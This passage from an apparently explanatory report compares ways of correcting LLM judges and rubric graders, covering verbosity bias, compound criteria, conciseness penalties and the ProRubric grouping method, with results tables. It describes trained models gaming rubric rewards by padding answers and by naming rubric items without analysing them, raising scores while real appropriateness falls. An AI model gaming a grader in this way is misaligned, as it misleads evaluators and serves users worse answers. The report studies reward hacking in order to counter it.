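| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Eight of the ten changes moved the judge towards the longer text. On average, the bias rose from 0.18 with the plain prompt to 0.30 with reasoning and 0.33 with the combined strategy. The figures are noisy, and all five judges saw the same pairs, so the eight changes aren't independent evidence. Still, they give no reason to expect careful judging to remove the bias. Position swap changed the bias by up to 0.16, and Soumik found no strategy that reduced it across all the models.

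The bias rose for four of the five judges under the combined strategy. This is surprising because the strategy turns disagreements into ties, which should pull the bias towards zero. The strategy's rubric may be responsible, since completeness and reasoning depth both favour a longer answer and none of the five criteria rewards brevity. But the rubric can't explain the results for reasoning alone. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

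The same strategies often improved the judges in other ways. The next table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with human labels compared with the plain prompt. The first figure in each cell is for 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

| Judge | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
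|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy's gains are statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for Llama 3.3-70B, after correcting for testing 20 combinations. On LLMBar, Llama scored 13 points lower with the same strategy. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so turning a disagreement into a tie can discard a correct verdict.

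Reasoning was the safest choice because it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. It is also the easiest to use in rubric grading, where the judge grades a single answer and there is no order to swap. But a judge's agreement with people can rise while its bias toward padding also grows, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 here. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor way to test whether a change corrects for length.

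### When graders don't follow strict instructions

The HealthBench prompt tells graders to pass a criterion only if the answer meets every part of it, and so does the template that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Even so, the most common type of wrong credit they found, at 36.0%, was for answers that met only part of a requirement. The instruction may have prevented other such errors, but only a comparison with a prompt that lacks it could show that.

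The training grader's prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was similarly strict. It described a "strict binary rubric judge" and required the answer to meet all of a criterion's requirements. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it still raised the reward by 7.3 points, although some of that credit may have been correct. The prompt also asked for verdicts on all criteria at once and forbade explanations, so the grader couldn't write out a check of each part before answering.

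Rubric writers can split a compound criterion instead of relying on the instruction. The criterion on blood in pregnancy could become one item about plasma volume rising more than red cell mass and another about dilution. The grader then judges one thing at a time, but an answer that meets only one item would earn partial credit, which the original criterion didn't allow. To keep the requirement all-or-nothing, a program can award the points only when the grader marks both items as met. Splitting addresses false positives on compound criteria, but not those where the grader accepts a related idea in place of the required one.

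Changing the grader has a better-documented effect than changing its instructions, as the gap in false positives between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B showed.

### Deciding what counts as verbose

A rubric can penalise length directly with a criterion such as HealthBench's "Is overly verbose". The grader then needs a definition of "verbose". If it judges by word count alone, it will produce false positives, taking points from long answers that are full of useful information.

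That error appears in an experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which mainly studies whether language models can predict their own behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned to predict its own outputs, rated answers on several scales, including verbosity from 0 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the rating prompt over five rounds to bring the ratings closer to human labels. In each round, GPT-OSS-20B rated ten practice answers and described how it had reached its ratings.

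The original prompt described helpfulness but barely explained the verbosity scale. The first rewrite defined the scale but told the rater to estimate length first, and equated long lists with a 3 and "walls of text" with a 4. In the next round, the rater gave 4s to answers that people had rated 2. The rater's explanation was that it had given a 3 or 4 to almost anything longer than three sentences, regardless of whether the extra detail was useful. The first rewrite probably encouraged this.

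Opus then added the calibration that a long answer should get a 1 or a 2 if every part adds something new and useful, and a 3 or a 4 only if it has substantial repetition, filler, tangents or excessive examples. A stricter later version required the rater to be able to point to sentences that repeat earlier information, because "New information, even if extensive, is NOT verbosity."

Even with that version, the rater gave a 3 to an answer it later described as long but not overly repetitive. The prompt required only a one-sentence reason, so the rater could give that score without citing any repeated sentences. The final rewrite instructed the rater to identify at least two places where the same information appears.

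With the final prompt, the mean squared error on 75 new answers was 0.613, a typical error of about 0.8 points on the scale. When Opus saw the scores and human labels but not the rater's descriptions, the same procedure ended with an error of 2.800. The definition of verbosity may explain little of this difference. The calibration also told the rater to choose 2 when uncertain, and most of the human labels were 1 or 2, so that instruction alone would have removed many large errors. GPT-OSS-20B without fine-tuning reached 0.427 with another prompt. Zeng and colleagues treat these runs as illustrative because they cover only one scale and one random seed.

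The definition also misses some answers that waste the reader's time. A 10,000-character reply about a baby's fever could avoid repetition and so not count as verbose, even though a worried parent would have to search it for the advice that matters. Repetition is the easiest kind of padding to define, but it did not raise scores in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. A better criterion would be whether the answer contains more than the user needs, though that is harder to judge.

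### Adding a criterion for conciseness

Graders may be least reliable when judging how much detail an answer should give. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' labels on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. The model came close to the average physician overall, but on the four "complex responses" criteria, which concern the appropriate level of detail, it scored 0.45 on balanced F1, compared with 0.57 for physicians. These were the lowest scores for both, and the model's was about what guessing would achieve. Physicians disagree a good deal about how long an answer should be, so a conciseness criterion needs a specific definition, such as putting the emergency advice in the first two sentences.

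A yes/no criterion on length also stops deterring extra length once an answer has failed it. Suppose a rubric has 100 positive points and deducts 5 for an overlong answer. An answer that has already lost the 5 points loses nothing more for another thousand words, and meeting one extra criterion worth 5 points makes up for the deduction. A per-character deduction, by contrast, keeps growing with length.

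A penalty that starts at a high threshold doesn't discourage growth below it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* penalized answers longer than 4,096 tokens whenever it trained a model against a rubric grader, and the deduction grew to half a point at 8,192 tokens. But the 11,700 characters that answers reached under the weighted sum are only about 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, so the typical answer could grow fourfold to that length without losing any reward.

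Health-SCORE has a standing conciseness criterion, but its training runs don't isolate the criterion's effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train with and without the criterion while keeping the rest of the rubric the same.

### Grouping criteria so that points can't be traded

When a rubric score is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missed emergency call by earning several easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that limits this. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, deciding on tests, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group.

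For criterion i with weight wᵢ, let qᵢ be 1 if the answer does what the criterion wants and 0 otherwise. For a penalty criterion, qᵢ is 1 when the fault is absent. Then

group verdict = product of qᵢ over the criteria in the group

group weight = sum of |wᵢ| over the same criteria

score = (sum of group weight × group verdict) ÷ (sum of group weights)

One unmet criterion makes the product zero. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence that names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

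For example, criteria in the haemophilia rubric could be put into two groups. The first would contain the two criteria about calling for help and have a weight of 20. The second would contain the criteria for fluid resuscitation and the specific dose and have a weight of 15. A failure clause would void the second group if the answer gave treatment advice without any call for help.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups only | Groups with failure clause |
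|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 (clipped from −0.12) | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a specific dose | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Adds a call for help at the end | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a call for help at the start | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Adds the dose and the early call | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row shows the limit of grouping. Scores still add up across groups, so the answer can complete the treatment group and get 0.43 while leaving out the emergency call. Only the failure clause prevents this, and someone has to think to write it in advance.

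Within a group, the incentives change considerably. If the criteria hold independently, a small rise in the chance of meeting one of them is worth

(group weight ÷ total weight) × (probability that all the others in the group hold)

If the other four criteria in a group are each met independently half the time, the probability that all four are met is 1 in 16. A model gains most by meeting the last missing criterion in a group it nearly completes, and little by meeting isolated criteria in a group it usually fails.

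Grouping would also change the effect of grading errors. With the 20% false-positive rate from the earlier invented example, a group with two unmet criteria would pass by mistake only 4% of the time. But if the grader wrongly fails 5% of met criteria, a group of eight met criteria would wrongly lose credit about a third of the time. These figures assume separate verdicts with independent errors, but the ProRubric grader receives one paragraph combining the criteria and the failure clause, and returns one verdict for the whole group. It therefore relies on the kind of instruction that graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often failed to follow.

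### What grouping changed

Before training any model, the researchers tested the new rewards on edited answers. The figures are changes in reward, on a 100-point scale. "Grouped, original wording" keeps each criterion's text and adds only an instruction to the grader that all criteria in a group must hold.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
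| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase changed each reward by about one point, so grouping removed nearly all the gain from naming an item. Only ProRubric clearly penalised the needless test. Deleting the key advice still lowered the rewards very little, perhaps because the untrained answers already failed most groups, so their rewards had little room to fall.

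They then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria not used in training, and all figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
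| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with explicit failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and also improved coverage. Appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's score, so ProRubric recovered about 38% of the points lost in training. With the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 and the weighted sum scored 29.5.

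Changing the weights did not help. The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into small deductions. An answer could still make up for points lost on one criterion with points from another, which fits the paper's argument that the problem comes from adding up the points.

The table is weaker evidence for the details of ProRubric. Asking the grader for one mark from 1 to 10 after reading the whole checklist worked just as well, and so did giving groups partial credit. Removing the explicit failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. In science, however,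 an overall mark and grouping with the original wording each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewriting seems to matter there.

ProRubric's answers were still long, averaging 9,800 characters. The reward tests suggest that this is because grouping increased the reward for adding relevant material that no criterion had asked for. In medicine, naming an item earned 2.2 points, which was 6% of what such material earned. The material must therefore have earned between 33 and 41 points, compared with 22.7 under the weighted sum. Grouping also reduced the reward for merely naming an item. These changes are an improvement for readers who want completeness, but they do nothing to make answers shorter.

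Length doesn't explain all of the benefit, however. When the researchers limited both models to 2,048 tokens, judges without a rubric chose ProRubric's medical answers over those of the model trained on the weighted sum in 83% of decided pairs. When ProRubric was compared with the untrained model, the result depended on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, although having another model write them changed appropriateness by less than two points.

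Grouping also has drawbacks. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that call for broad coverage, the 4B model trained with ProRubric scored 61.1, while the one trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9. The automatic checks on the rewritten rubrics confirm that each criterion belongs to exactly one group, but they don't check whether the new description is medically correct. Developers also learn less about what went wrong from a benchmark that reports two to five verdicts per answer than from one that reports thirty.

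### The corrections compared

The table includes the length adjustment from the previous section.

| Correction | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the grader to ignore length | A line in the prompt | Credit for length itself, which seems rare | Credit for text that resembles the required content |
| Credit only stated content, with a quotation | More output for each verdict | Credit for unstated content (effect unmeasured) | Quotations that only look right; harm that no criterion covers |
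| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | More output for each verdict | Some wrong pairwise choices | Verbosity bias, which stayed the same or moved towards longer text |
| Use a more accurate grader | A higher cost per verdict | More than half of false positives in one comparison | Harm that no criterion covers |
| Split compound criteria | Rewriting the rubric | Full credit for half a requirement | Credit for related but wrong content |
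| Add a conciseness criterion | A clear definition, checked against people | Part of the missing cost of length | Unreliable verdicts; no further cost once the answer has lost the points |
| Group criteria and add failure clauses | A model to rewrite each rubric once | Trading a missed essential for easy points within a group | Rewards for adding content across groups |
| Give one overall mark | A different scoring prompt | In medicine, about as much as grouping | No verdicts on single criteria |
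| Adjust scores for length | A slope and a reference length | The average advantage of longer answers | Every wrong verdict; lost credit for useful content |
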